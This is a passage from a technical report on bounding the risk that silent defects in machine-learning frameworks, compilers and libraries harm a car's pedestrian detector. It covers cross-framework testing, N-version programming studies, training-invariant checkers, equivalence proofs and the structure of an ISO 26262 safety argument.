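Two correct frameworks can give slightly different results because they may add the same numbers in different orders. Each 32-bit operation can round its result by up to 6 parts in 100 million, and one output of a large convolution may be the sum of 4,608 products (a 3 × 3 window over 512 channels). If every rounding error went the same way, the total error could reach about 0.00027 of the products' combined size. Errors mostly cancel, so a typical error is closer to √4,608 × 0.00000006, or 0.000004 of that size, and the two frameworks can differ by about that much.

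A detector has many layers, so it is easier to measure the rounding error than to calculate it. The carmaker can run the model with 64-bit numbers, which makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, and use the result as a reference. Suppose the detector gives each possible pedestrian a score between 0 and 1, and on 1,000 ordinary images the 32-bit scores are within 0.00002 of the reference. A tolerance of 0.0001 then leaves a fivefold margin. On a new image, the team might see one of these patterns:

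| PyTorch, 32-bit | Second framework, 32-bit | PyTorch, 64-bit | Second framework, 64-bit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83142 | 0.83143 | 0.83142 | 0.83142 | Rounding |
| 0.83142 | 0.82910 | 0.83142 | 0.83142 | A fault in the second framework's 32-bit code |
| 0.83142 | 0.82910 | 0.83142 | 0.82910 | Different definitions, or a fault at both precisions |
| 0.82910 | 0.82910 | 0.82910 | 0.82910 | Both are right, or both have the same fault |

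Frameworks often define the same operation differently, so their results can differ even when neither has a defect. Batch normalisation, for example, divides a layer's values by the square root of the sum of their variance and a small constant, which defaults to 0.00001 in PyTorch and 0.001 in Keras. If the variance is 0.01, the results differ by about 5%. The model conversion therefore has to copy the constant as well as the weights.

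The tolerance should also be small enough that any defect it hides does little harm. Suppose the car brakes for scores above 0.5, and 2% of scores are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55. Only about 4 scores in 100,000 are then within 0.0001 of the threshold, so a shift smaller than the tolerance could change very few decisions.

On a vehicle chip that uses 8-bit numbers, rounding alone might move scores by 0.02. With a tolerance that wide, a defect could change up to 0.8% of decisions without being flagged. Averaging the differences over many images helps, because rounding moves scores in both directions, whereas a defect may always move them the same way. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.01, their average over 10,000 images is accurate to about 0.0001. A constant shift of 0.001 would be obvious in that average, though undetectable in any single image. Converting a model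 to 8 bits can also cause a small shift, so the team would still have to find the cause.

### What cross-framework testing has found

CRADLE was the first tool to test frameworks this way. It ran public Keras models on different underlying libraries and compared the outputs. LEMON later altered the models in ways that made the differences larger, and Audee also looked for models that produced invalid numbers. *COMET* reports 32 new bugs in eight libraries and converters. Developers confirmed 21 of them and fixed seven. The 32 bugs include crashes and invalid numbers as well as inconsistent outputs.

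Later tests with CRADLE, LEMON and COMET found few silent defects. Mu and colleagues report that these tools rarely detected inconsistent outputs but produced many duplicate reports of crashes and invalid numbers. The frameworks may still have had silent defects, because such tools test only a small part of the code. In the *COMET* experiments, six hours of testing with Muffin covered only 16% of the branches in TensorFlow's code for building and running models, and CRADLE and LEMON covered less.

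These tools also can't measure how often two frameworks are wrong together. They report a crash or an invalid number only if it doesn't occur in every framework, and a wrong output only if the frameworks' outputs differ, so a fault that affects all of them in the same way counts as a pass. Estimating how common such faults are requires experiments where the correct output is known.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

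*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It tested an approach that engineers were already using in aircraft and railways, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system compares their outputs or takes a majority vote. On the Airbus A310, for instance, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold.

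Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification, which had been corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs with those of a 28th program that they had tested much more heavily.

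Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Using programs from two universities didn't prevent joint failures, many of which involved programs from both.

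About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to treat nearly equal numbers as equal. With a tolerance of one part in a million, angles of 0 and 0.001 radians would count as different, but their cosines, 1 and 0.9999995, would count as equal. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that even apparently different mistakes could cause correlated failures, because some inputs are difficult for several parts of a solution.

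Redundancy still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, reanalysed the data and found that, on average, a majority vote of three programs failed 19 times less often than a single program. But this factor fell to 7 without the four worst programs and rose to 59 without the ten worst. In a second experiment, with 20 programs under six sets of conditions, it ranged from about 2 to 64. A carmaker therefore can't apply a factor from one of these experiments to PyTorch and TensorFlow.

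*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems instead of students. Of 69 attempts in Python, Rust and Pascal, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the first has a radius of about 5 and the second a radius of 1.

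The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, but that comparison overstates the benefit of voting because one program caused 10,469 of the failures, more than half of the total. The other 47 averaged only 173. Voting easily corrects one bad program, but it doesn't help when most programs in a group share a fault. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

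### Why separate development does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that joint failures should be expected even if the teams have no contact. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team writes a program that fails on input x. A difficult input has a high θ. The average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, is p, the failure probability of a typical program.

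For a given input, two separate teams both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of that square. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The first term is the answer under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely.

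Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.0001. Then:

p = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0011

P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² = 0.0001

If the programs failed independently, both would fail on the same input with a probability of 0.0011², or about 0.0000012. Joint failures are about 83 times as common as that, because a failure of one program suggests that the input is hard. Once the first program has failed, the second fails with a probability of about 9%, rather than 0.11%.

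Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams deliberately develop in different ways. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the result becomes:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, but it can be negative if an input that is hard for one tends to be easy for the other. Joint failures are then rarer than under independence. In the example, the result depends on how many of the hard inputs are the same:

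| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | P(both fail) | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0001 | 83 times |
| Half | 0.00005 | 41 times |
| One in ten | 0.00001 | 8 times |
| One in 100 | 0.0000012 | The same |
| None | 0.0000002 | About one sixth |

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming the negative covariance in the bottom row for a real application. They also point out that these formulas describe averages over all the programs teams might have written. A particular pair can be much better or worse than average, so engineers have to measure it.

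### What PyTorch and TensorFlow have in common

The models assume that the teams work separately, but frameworks also share code. If both runs use the same faulty component, they can give the same wrong answer even if the rest of the software is different.

| Shared cause | How a fault can affect both runs | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor library | Both frameworks pass convolutions to cuDNN on an Nvidia GPU | Run the second framework on an ordinary processor |
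| Compiler | Nvidia's ptxas produces the machine code for both | Use another maker's chip for one run |
| Exchange format | A converter writes a wrong setting into an ONNX file that both engines read | Include the original PyTorch model in the comparison |
| Copied algorithm | Both frameworks use the same unstable formula | Compare with a 64-bit result or a different formula |
| Ambiguous specification | Both teams choose the same wrong interpretation | Work out small cases by hand |
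| The project's own code | The same faulty program prepares the images for both | Write a second one for the test |

Two teams might both copy a common formula for variance, which subtracts the square of the average from the average of the squares. If the values are around 10,000, their squares are around 100 million, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the subtraction cannot recover a true variance of 1. Two frameworks that use this formula could both return zero, and their agreement would look like evidence that the result is correct.

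Runs on different hardware still share a fault if the faulty code is higher in the stack, and comparing a CPU with a GPU would have missed nearly all of the TransFuzz bugs. TransFuzz also transferred bug patterns to TensorFlow and MindSpore, which makes sense only if different frameworks tend to have similar faults.

AI coding tools may become another shared cause of defects, since contributors to different frameworks can use the same model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 language models on 224 short problems. A majority vote of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of model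 mattered much more than the programming language. The study used contest problems rather than numerical libraries, but its results suggest that rewriting an operator in another language with the same model adds little protection.

### How far a second framework lowers m

In the running example, the project's checks miss one harmful corruption in ten, so m is 0.1. If a second framework then misses a share s of the corruptions that got past those checks, m becomes 0.1 × s. With the other factors unchanged, the result depends almost entirely on s:

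| Assumption | s | m | Bound per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second framework | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Failures are independent | 0.0011 | 0.00011 | 0.00002 |
| Failures are related as in the Eckhardt-Lee example | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.0018 |
| The same, but half of the corruptions arise in training and the team compares only the finished model | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.011 |

The bottom row is probably the most relevant to a carmaker that converts its detector to ONNX and compares the outputs. The comparison catches most corruptions that arise when the model runs but none that arise in training, so the bound falls by less than half.

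The 9% from the Eckhardt-Lee example is only a rough estimate of the share that the comparison misses. It is too high in that two wrong answers still raise an alarm if they differ, but too low in that it leaves out errors smaller than the tolerance. Such small errors may be common among corruptions that have already passed the project's other checks.

To estimate s, the carmaker could collect past silent bugs in PyTorch, rebuild the program that triggers each one, and run it in the second framework. Suppose it does this for 60 bugs and the second framework gives the same wrong answer for three. The estimate of s is then 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 14%. The carmaker has to leave out bugs that people found by comparing frameworks, because such comparisons only reveal bugs that the frameworks don't share.

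Even then, the estimate is probably too low for the defects that remain. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes each program more reliable but can make the programs less diverse. Testing frameworks against each other would have this effect. Suppose PyTorch starts with 100 silent defects, ten of which also exist in TensorFlow. If comparisons between the two reveal 80 of the 90 unshared defects and developers fix them, 20 defects remain in PyTorch, and s rises from 0.1 to 0.5 because ten of those 20 are shared.

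A more direct method is to run both frameworks on the same random tests and check each against an oracle that uses neither, such as a slow, simple implementation of a single operator. If PyTorch fails F₁ of T tests and the second framework fails F₂, Nogueira and colleagues calculate the number of joint failures expected under independence as F₁ × F₂ / T. With 50 and 40 failures in 100,000 tests, that is 0.02. If the team finds ten joint failures, the frameworks clearly do not fail independently, and the second one fails on about 20% of the tests that PyTorch fails. But the 50 failures may come from only three or four faults, in which case the 20% is much less certain than it would be if each failure came from a separate fault.

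If the team finds no joint failures, it still can't assume independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify that assumption at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software. The carmaker's target is less strict, but a small sample creates a similar difficulty. If PyTorch fails only ten tests and the second framework passes all ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on s is still 0.26, even if each failure comes from a different fault.

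## Checking the trained and deployed model independently of the tool

A second framework is about as complicated as the first and has silent defects of its own, so many safety engineers would rather directly check what the tool produced, which here means the particular detector and build that go into the vehicle. In their view, if those are sound, it doesn't matter how many defects PyTorch contains.

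A release carries an uncaught harmful corruption only if the tools corrupted it and the checks then passed it. The chance of both happening can't exceed the chance that the checks pass a corrupted release. If that chance is at most 0.02, the carmaker can claim the bound of 0.02 from the running example without knowing N, q or c.

ISO 26262 classifies a tool as TCL1, which requires no qualification, when there is high confidence that the tool's errors will be detected. *Qualifying Software Tools According to ISO 26262*, by Conrad, Munier and Rauch, describes how a MathWorks code generator reached TCL1 under a 2009 draft of the standard. Users had to follow a complete prescribed sequence of checks on their models and the generated code. If they followed only a suitable part of the sequence, the generator was classified as TCL2. Two of the paper's three authors worked for MathWorks, and the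 third worked for TÜV SÜD, which assessed the generator.

IEC 61508 calls for evidence that a tool conforms to its specification if its output can end up in the product's code. Conrad and colleagues say that a user without such evidence can instead look for errors in the output, for example by back-to-back testing, where two versions of a program are run on the same inputs and their results compared. Slotosch and colleagues read the standard more strictly and say it always requires qualification for such tools.

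Checking the model itself also catches mistakes that the tool didn't cause. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) traced 88 silent training errors to their causes. About half were in frameworks, mathematical operators or compilers, but a third were in the users' own code and 12% in hardware.

### Gradients and weight updates

Before a long training run, the team can test whether the framework computes gradients correctly. A gradient is the rate at which the loss L changes as one weight w changes. The team can measure it by moving the weight a small distance h in each direction:

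gradient ≈ (L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

If L is w³ and w is 2, the true gradient is 12, and with h = 0.001 the formula gives 12.000001. With 32-bit numbers, rounding could add an error of up to about 0.0005, so testers usually use 64-bit numbers. A 64-bit test doesn't check the 16-bit code that the real training may use.

Checking the gradient of every weight in a network with 10 million weights would need 20 million loss calculations, so the team has to sample. If a defect corrupts the gradients of 1% of the weights, a random sample of 300 weights misses it about 5% of the time.

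This check can detect defects like the wrong hardswish gradient that TransFuzz found, provided the test inputs trigger them. It works badly at corners, where a function's slope changes abruptly. For example, the common function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope is 0 below zero and 1 above it. At zero itself, the formula gives 0.5, but frameworks normally return 0. Testers therefore avoid such points and miss any defect that occurs only there. The check also relies on the framework to calculate the loss, so it can miss an error in that calculation if the gradient matches the incorrect loss.

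Simon's defect would pass too, because the gradients were correct and PyTorch lost the update afterwards. The team can catch it by calculating one update separately and comparing it with PyTorch's result. The simplest training method subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from the old weight, so the calculation takes one line of code. Like a single-step comparison between frameworks, the test has to use the real device and memory layout.

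*Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* proposes TheDeepChecker, a tool that automates checks on training programs. According to *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a similar tool for PyTorch, TheDeepChecker first examines the data, the starting weights and the initial loss. For example, a classifier with ten equally likely classes should start with a loss near ln(10), or 2.3. TheDeepChecker then tests whether the network can fit a single batch of data, and finally monitors the training run. Fitting one batch is a weak test for a defect like Simon's, because half a network can often memorise a small batch.

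### Rules that a training run should obey

Some defects appear only in a large training run. In 2022, Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs. It split most layers between GPUs but copied some small ones in full to each. A bug in the DeepSpeed library limited the size of the gradients for these small layers on only the first GPU, so the copies slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed only after ten days, while investigating another error. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging the mismatched copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

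Their tool, TrainCheck, looks for broken rules, or invariants, instead of watching the loss. In BLOOM's case, the broken rule was that all copies of a layer must be identical. Since nobody could write thousands of such rules by hand, TrainCheck derives them from example programs that work:

1. It records the function calls in each example and every change to the model and its optimiser, the component that updates the weights.
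2. It proposes rules from five templates. One template requires two values to be equal, for instance, and another requires one event to happen during another.
3. It looks for a condition that separates the cases where a proposed rule held from those where it didn't, and drops the rule if it finds none. The rule about identical copies applies only to layers that aren't split between GPUs.
4. It checks the remaining rules while the real model trains.

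The examples can be small. The rules in the experiments came from runs with at most four GPUs and 100 steps.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. Detectors that watched the loss, accuracy and gradient size found two, and a tool that checks array shapes found one. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) describes the usual signals as coarse, noisy and only periodically sampled.

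TrainCheck missed a defect that made the software miscount steps and end a run early, and another that lost some of a model's weights when saving it. The second is the same kind of defect as the save-and-reload bugs in Keras.

Two misses in 20 give a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate of about 1% to 32%. But somebody had already noticed and diagnosed all 20 errors, and several were users' mistakes, so the carmaker can't use 10% as its m. The result also depends on the examples. For the 18 errors TrainCheck could detect, the average detection rate was 82% with two similar programs as examples and 76% with five random tutorials.

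On 63 programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false positive rate stayed below 2% when the rules came from five or six examples. A team may still have many alarms to read. For one real bug, 48 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were irrelevant, though many of these were easy to dismiss, such as alarms that the model never used a function it wasn't supposed to use. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%.

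TrainCheck examines only Python code and interferes with torch.compile, so it can't inspect compiled calculations. It also stores a short fingerprint of each array instead of the numbers, so it can detect that two copies differ but not that both contain the same wrong number. One of its rules requires each optimiser step to change the model's weights. A completely frozen model breaks that rule, but Simon's half-frozen network might not, if a change to any of the weights satisfies the rule. The examples also run on the same framework as the real model. If a defect is active in all of them, its effects will look normal.

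### Proving that the parallel version is equivalent

The BLOOM error arose from dividing work between GPUs. Suppose a calculation is 3 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 22, and one GPU computes the 12 while another computes the 10. The software must then add the two parts and give both GPUs the total. If it skips that step, each GPU continues with a wrong number.

Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, found 79 bugs in the parallel parts of three training systems. Their tool, also called TrainVerify, compares the plan for many GPUs with the plan for a single one. It replaces the numbers with algebraic symbols, and a solver tries to prove that both plans give the same result for every input. The algebra is exact, so the comparison needs no numerical tolerance.

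Because a large model is too big to verify in one piece, TrainVerify splits both plans into matching stages and proves each stage separately. It can also shrink the arrays because an operation such as matrix multiplication repeats the same calculation for every element. Lu and colleagues prove that a result for the small arrays holds for the full-sized ones. Verification took 12 minutes for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and nine hours for a DeepSeek model with 671 billion. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs, and TrainVerify rejected each faulty plan within a minute.

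The proof covers the plan but not the software that carries it out. It leaves out rounding, communication libraries, the low-level code for each operator and the handling of memory buffers. It therefore does not cover Simon's defect, which wrote the update to the wrong buffer. TrainVerify also gets the single-GPU plan from the same framework as the parallel one, so an error in reading the developer's program could affect both plans.

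*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) notes that testing a model against a trusted reference gives only empirical evidence. It describes several tools that compare computation graphs by applying rules known to preserve their meaning, and proposes one for models written in different frameworks. A pedestrian detector needs less elaborate parallel training than a large language model, so the carmaker would benefit more from a similar proof for its compiler.

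### A simple interpreter for the compiled model

The carmaker can write its own reference interpreter for the parts a proof leaves out. This slow program reads the trained model and carries out one operation at a time with plain loops and 64-bit numbers, without merging operations or calling a vendor's library. The team then compares the interpreter's outputs with those of the compiled detector, as it would with a second framework, but the interpreter is small enough for an engineer to read in full.

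The work is manageable. Lu and colleagues took 32 hours to rewrite 40 operators for their solver in 500 lines of Python. The interpreter's speed is a bigger limitation. If the detector needs 10 billion multiplications per image and the interpreter performs a billion per second, 1,000 images take nearly three hours.

Comparing individual layers makes the test more sensitive. The team gives the interpreter the same numbers that entered the compiled layer, so rounding errors from earlier layers don't build up and the tolerance can be much tighter. This is possible only where the compiled program exposes intermediate results, since compilers merge many layers. The team should also process whole sequences of images in order, because the counter bug in torch.compile appeared only on the fifth call.

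An interpreter can reveal faulty translations, unsound optimisations and errors in vendor libraries, but only on the inputs the team tries. Like any test of the finished model, it can't reveal a defect in training. The interpreter and the compiled detector also use the same exported model file, and their developers may have misunderstood an operator in the same way. If GCC builds both programs, they also share a compiler, which the carmaker can avoid by building the interpreter with a different one and turning optimisation off.

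### Tests on the vehicle's computer

The carmaker should run these comparisons on the computer that goes into the vehicle, since a desktop GPU uses different machine code and drivers. Tests designed from the source code alone can miss parts of the machine code, as Bagnara shows with a short C function that adds up numbers in a loop. Calling the function with the input 1 runs every line of the source. When the compiler optimises the function, it adds a faster loop that handles four numbers at a time and runs only for inputs of 5 or more, so the test with input 1 never reaches it. Bagnara says that tests which fully cover the decisions in a program's source may cover only 50 to 80% of those in the machine code.

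A neural network compiler can add similar special cases for particular array sizes. The carmaker should therefore test the exact build it will ship, with the image sizes and batch sizes that occur in the vehicle.

Realistic inputs also matter when testing the chip. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that GPUs with hardware faults often pass general stress tests but fail on specific training data. Its diagnosis system, SDCHunter, reruns the exact workload and data that caused a failure, and has handled 40 incidents at ByteDance. The carmaker could likewise replay recorded drives on the chip. A replay may still miss faults that depend on heat or on other programs running at the same time. It also uses the vehicle's image-preparation code, so it may miss defects in that code.

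### What 10,000 test images can reveal

Most projects rely heavily on measuring accuracy, which can miss a defect that affects a small group. Suppose 0.1% of the images the detector will see show somebody in a wheelchair, and a silent defect makes it miss 20% of those people. A random set of 10,000 test images contains about ten from this group, and the faulty detector detects all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. The defect raises the overall miss rate by 0.02 percentage points, which is about a tenth of the standard error of a 4% miss rate measured on 10,000 images.

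Even if the detector does miss one of the ten, the team can't conclude that a tool is at fault, because sound detectors miss people too. Suppose a sound detector misses 4% of this group:

| Images from the group | Misses that trigger an investigation | Chance of investigating a sound detector | Chance of investigating the faulty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 or more | 34% | 89% |
| 10 | 2 or more | 6% | 62% |
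| 50 | 5 or more | 5% | 98% |

Fifty images that show a wheelchair make a good test for that group, but a random sample would need about 50,000 images to include that many. Collecting the 50 on purpose takes much less work, but only works if somebody has thought of the group. A compiler defect may depend on something less obvious than a wheelchair, such as the number of people in the picture.

A more basic weakness of an accuracy test is that it can't separate errors caused by a tool defect from ordinary errors. If the requirement is 94% and the detector scores 95%, the tools may have worked correctly, or a defect may have lowered the score by two points. If the detector meets its requirement, this doesn't matter for conditions that the test images represent well. But errors from a defect may be distributed differently from ordinary errors, and a defect could do most of its damage in conditions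 the images hardly cover.

Teams still use benchmark scores to approve their tools. *AdNanny* (2026) describes a language model for advertising whose developers checked their training software against a reference implementation. After they aligned the operator settings, the two versions scored 86.62% and 87.26% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The developers also compared results on a task of their own, and concluded that the software introduced no hidden regressions. With 164 problems, a score near 87% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the close match on HumanEval is weak evidence against a loss of two or three points.

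### The compiler fault that Anthropic's evaluations missed

In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations missed a bug in the XLA compiler that affected Claude. The bug was latent until 25 August, when Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next word. The company withdrew the change from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but found only later, with the help of users' reports, that Opus 3 was also affected. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), adds that model on 12 September. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

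Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that this bug and two others "intermittently degraded" Claude's responses. Intermittent faults are hard to find with benchmarks. If a fault affects one answer in 200, the score falls by at most half a percentage point, and by less if the model recovers later in its answer from a badly chosen word.

One of the other two faults was easier to recognise because, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The postmortem also says that Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. That test wouldn't catch the compiler fault if the wrong words were ordinary English ones. A more suitable check would sort all the candidate words by probability and compare the top of the list with the compiled program's choice. This check needs only a few lines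 of code, but Anthropic would have had to run it on the affected chips under the conditions that triggered the fault. Anthropic responded to the compiler fault by replacing the approximate selection method with an exact one.

### Multiplying by the chance that a checker is imperfect

A simple check might also be perfect, meaning that it would never fail however long it ran. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) expresses this advantage as a formula. The formula applies to a safety system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is complicated and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it might be perfect. Sizewell B has this arrangement, with about 100,000 lines of software in its main protection system and a much simpler hard-wired backup.

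Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that it fails every time A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here because whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on the particular demand. Once both probabilities are known, learning that B has a flaw somewhere doesn't change the chance that A fails on a given demand. The failure probabilities of two ordinary programs, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, can't be multiplied this way because the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

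In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the engineers' doubts about them may be related. If they have misunderstood what the system should do, for instance, both channels may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared causes into one probability, C, and assume that the system always fails when one is present:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the engineers' estimates. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, uses the same C and P_A but sets P_B at 1 in 1,000. This lowers the bound only to 1.1 in 100,000, because C then accounts for most of it.

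For the carmaker, A is the set of tools, B is a checker and each release is a demand. In the running example, the probability that the tools harm a release is at most 0.2. If the checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, plus whatever the carmaker allows for C.

This works only if the checker could plausibly be perfect. A test on 10,000 images is certainly imperfect because it would miss some corruptions, so its p_B is 1 and the formula gives no reduction. A comparison with an interpreter on sample images fails for the same reason, even if the interpreter has no bugs. Better candidates are a proof that covers every input and a small program that compares the weights in the vehicle with the approved file, bit by bit.

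Even these are perfect only for the kinds of fault they cover. If a tenth of harmful corruptions fall outside a proof's scope, they alone contribute up to 0.02, ten times the 0.002, and other checks have to deal with them.

The engineers can also attach a confidence to each claim. Littlewood and Rushby summarise a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose the carmaker is 90% confident that the tools harm at most 20% of releases, and 95% confident that the checker's probability of imperfection is at most 1%. It can then be 85% confident that the product of these two probabilities is at most 0.002. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly verified software, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

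They extend the method to monitors that watch a system while it operates, and recommend monitoring whether the whole system is safe instead of whether each component meets its specification. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped in flight because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was producing the right commands but couldn't transmit them. A separate device also measured the fuel, but the warning system was designed to ignore its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

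In a car, a monitor might apply the brakes if radar reports an obstacle and the detector doesn't. The monitor would not depend on PyTorch, but it would be hard to claim that it is perfect, since radar can miss pedestrians. It could also brake for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of such false alarms in a similar way. If there is a 1% chance that the monitor has a fault that causes false alarms, and a monitor with that fault brakes needlessly once in 10,000 hours, the expected rate is one false alarm per million hours.

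### Whether the checks need a miss rate of their own

Someone who prefers to count defects can object that checking the output still leaves an unknown rate, which is how often the checks miss a corruption. An engineer who hasn't measured that rate has no better grounds for "high confidence" than one who hasn't counted the defects in PyTorch.

The objection is right that m needs evidence, but m is much easier to study than N. For a sampling test, part of the answer is simple arithmetic. The 0.11 for the wheelchair group applies to any defect that makes the detector miss 20% of those people, whether it is in PyTorch, the compiler or the carmaker's own code. For the rest, the carmaker can plant faults and count the misses, as *torchtest2* does with silent bugs to compare checking tools. If the checks catch 149 harmful planted faults out of 149, m is at most 0.02 with 95% confidence. But that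 holds only if the planted faults resemble real ones, and the defects this report has described need very different checks:

| Defect | A check that would probably catch it | A check that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong hardswish gradient | Numerical gradient check | Interpreter, which starts from finished weights |
| Simon's frozen weights | Separate calculation of one update | Numerical gradient check |
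| BLOOM's mismatched layers | Comparison of the copies on different GPUs | Monitoring the loss |
| Weights lost while saving | Comparison of the weights before and after | TrainCheck |
| Counter bug in torch.compile | Interpreter, over at least five calls | Interpreter, over one call |
| XLA's wrong choice of words | Exact sorting on the same chips | Benchmark scores |

The overall miss rate, m, therefore depends on how common each kind of defect is. Suppose half of the harmful corruptions arise in training and half in deployment. If the checks miss 40% of the training corruptions and 1% of the deployment corruptions, m is 0.205. Making the deployment checks perfect would lower m only to 0.20, while halving the misses in training would lower it to 0.105.

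## Writing the estimate into a safety argument and reviewing it

The carmaker now has some evidence about each factor and has to fit it into the written safety argument for the pedestrian detector. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through such an argument for a network that detects stop signs. An analysis of the whole vehicle determines how many signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. From that figure, engineers derive the requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where there is one within 80 metres. Hawkins addresses weaknesses of the network itself and assumes that systematic faults in the platform are handled elsewhere, so the carmaker has to write the claim about tools without an example to follow.

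A numerical requirement does help, because it defines what counts as harm. Suppose the pedestrian detector also has to reach 95%. If a sound detector would reach 98%, a defect is harmful only if it lowers the result by more than three percentage points. If a sound detector would reach only 95.5%, a drop of just over half a point is enough, so c is higher for the same set of defects.

### The claims and what they assume

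The top claim is that release 12 of the detector, as an example, meets its requirement on the vehicle's computer. Test results are the main evidence, but they are weak evidence about conditions that the test images hardly cover. The argument therefore needs a second claim, about the tools:

> The chance that a silent defect in the listed tools harmed release 12, and that the carmaker's checks missed the harm, is at most 0.02.

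The list has to give the exact versions of PyTorch, the compiler and the libraries, along with their settings and the chips they ran on. Each factor then needs evidence, and each piece of evidence depends on an assumption:

| Factor | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| N, remaining defects | Discovery curve and overlap between fuzzers | Users and fuzzers can recognise every kind of defect that matters |
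| q, chance of triggering one | Record of use, weighted by the carmaker's own mix of operators and data types | The recorded runs resemble the carmaker's, and somebody would have noticed a failure |
| c, chance that it does harm | Detectors trained with planted faults | The planted faults resemble the unknown ones |
| m, chance that the checks miss it | Blind trials of the checks on those detectors | The same, and the checks run on the build that goes into the vehicle |

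### Ranges instead of single values

The figure of 0.02 comes from four single values, and the engineers aren't sure of any of them. Suppose they are 90% confident that each factor lies in the following range:

| Factor | Middle value | 90% range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 200 | 40 to 1,000 | 38% |
| q | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.05 | 38% |
| c | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 7% |
| m | 0.1 | 0.033 to 0.3 | 18% |

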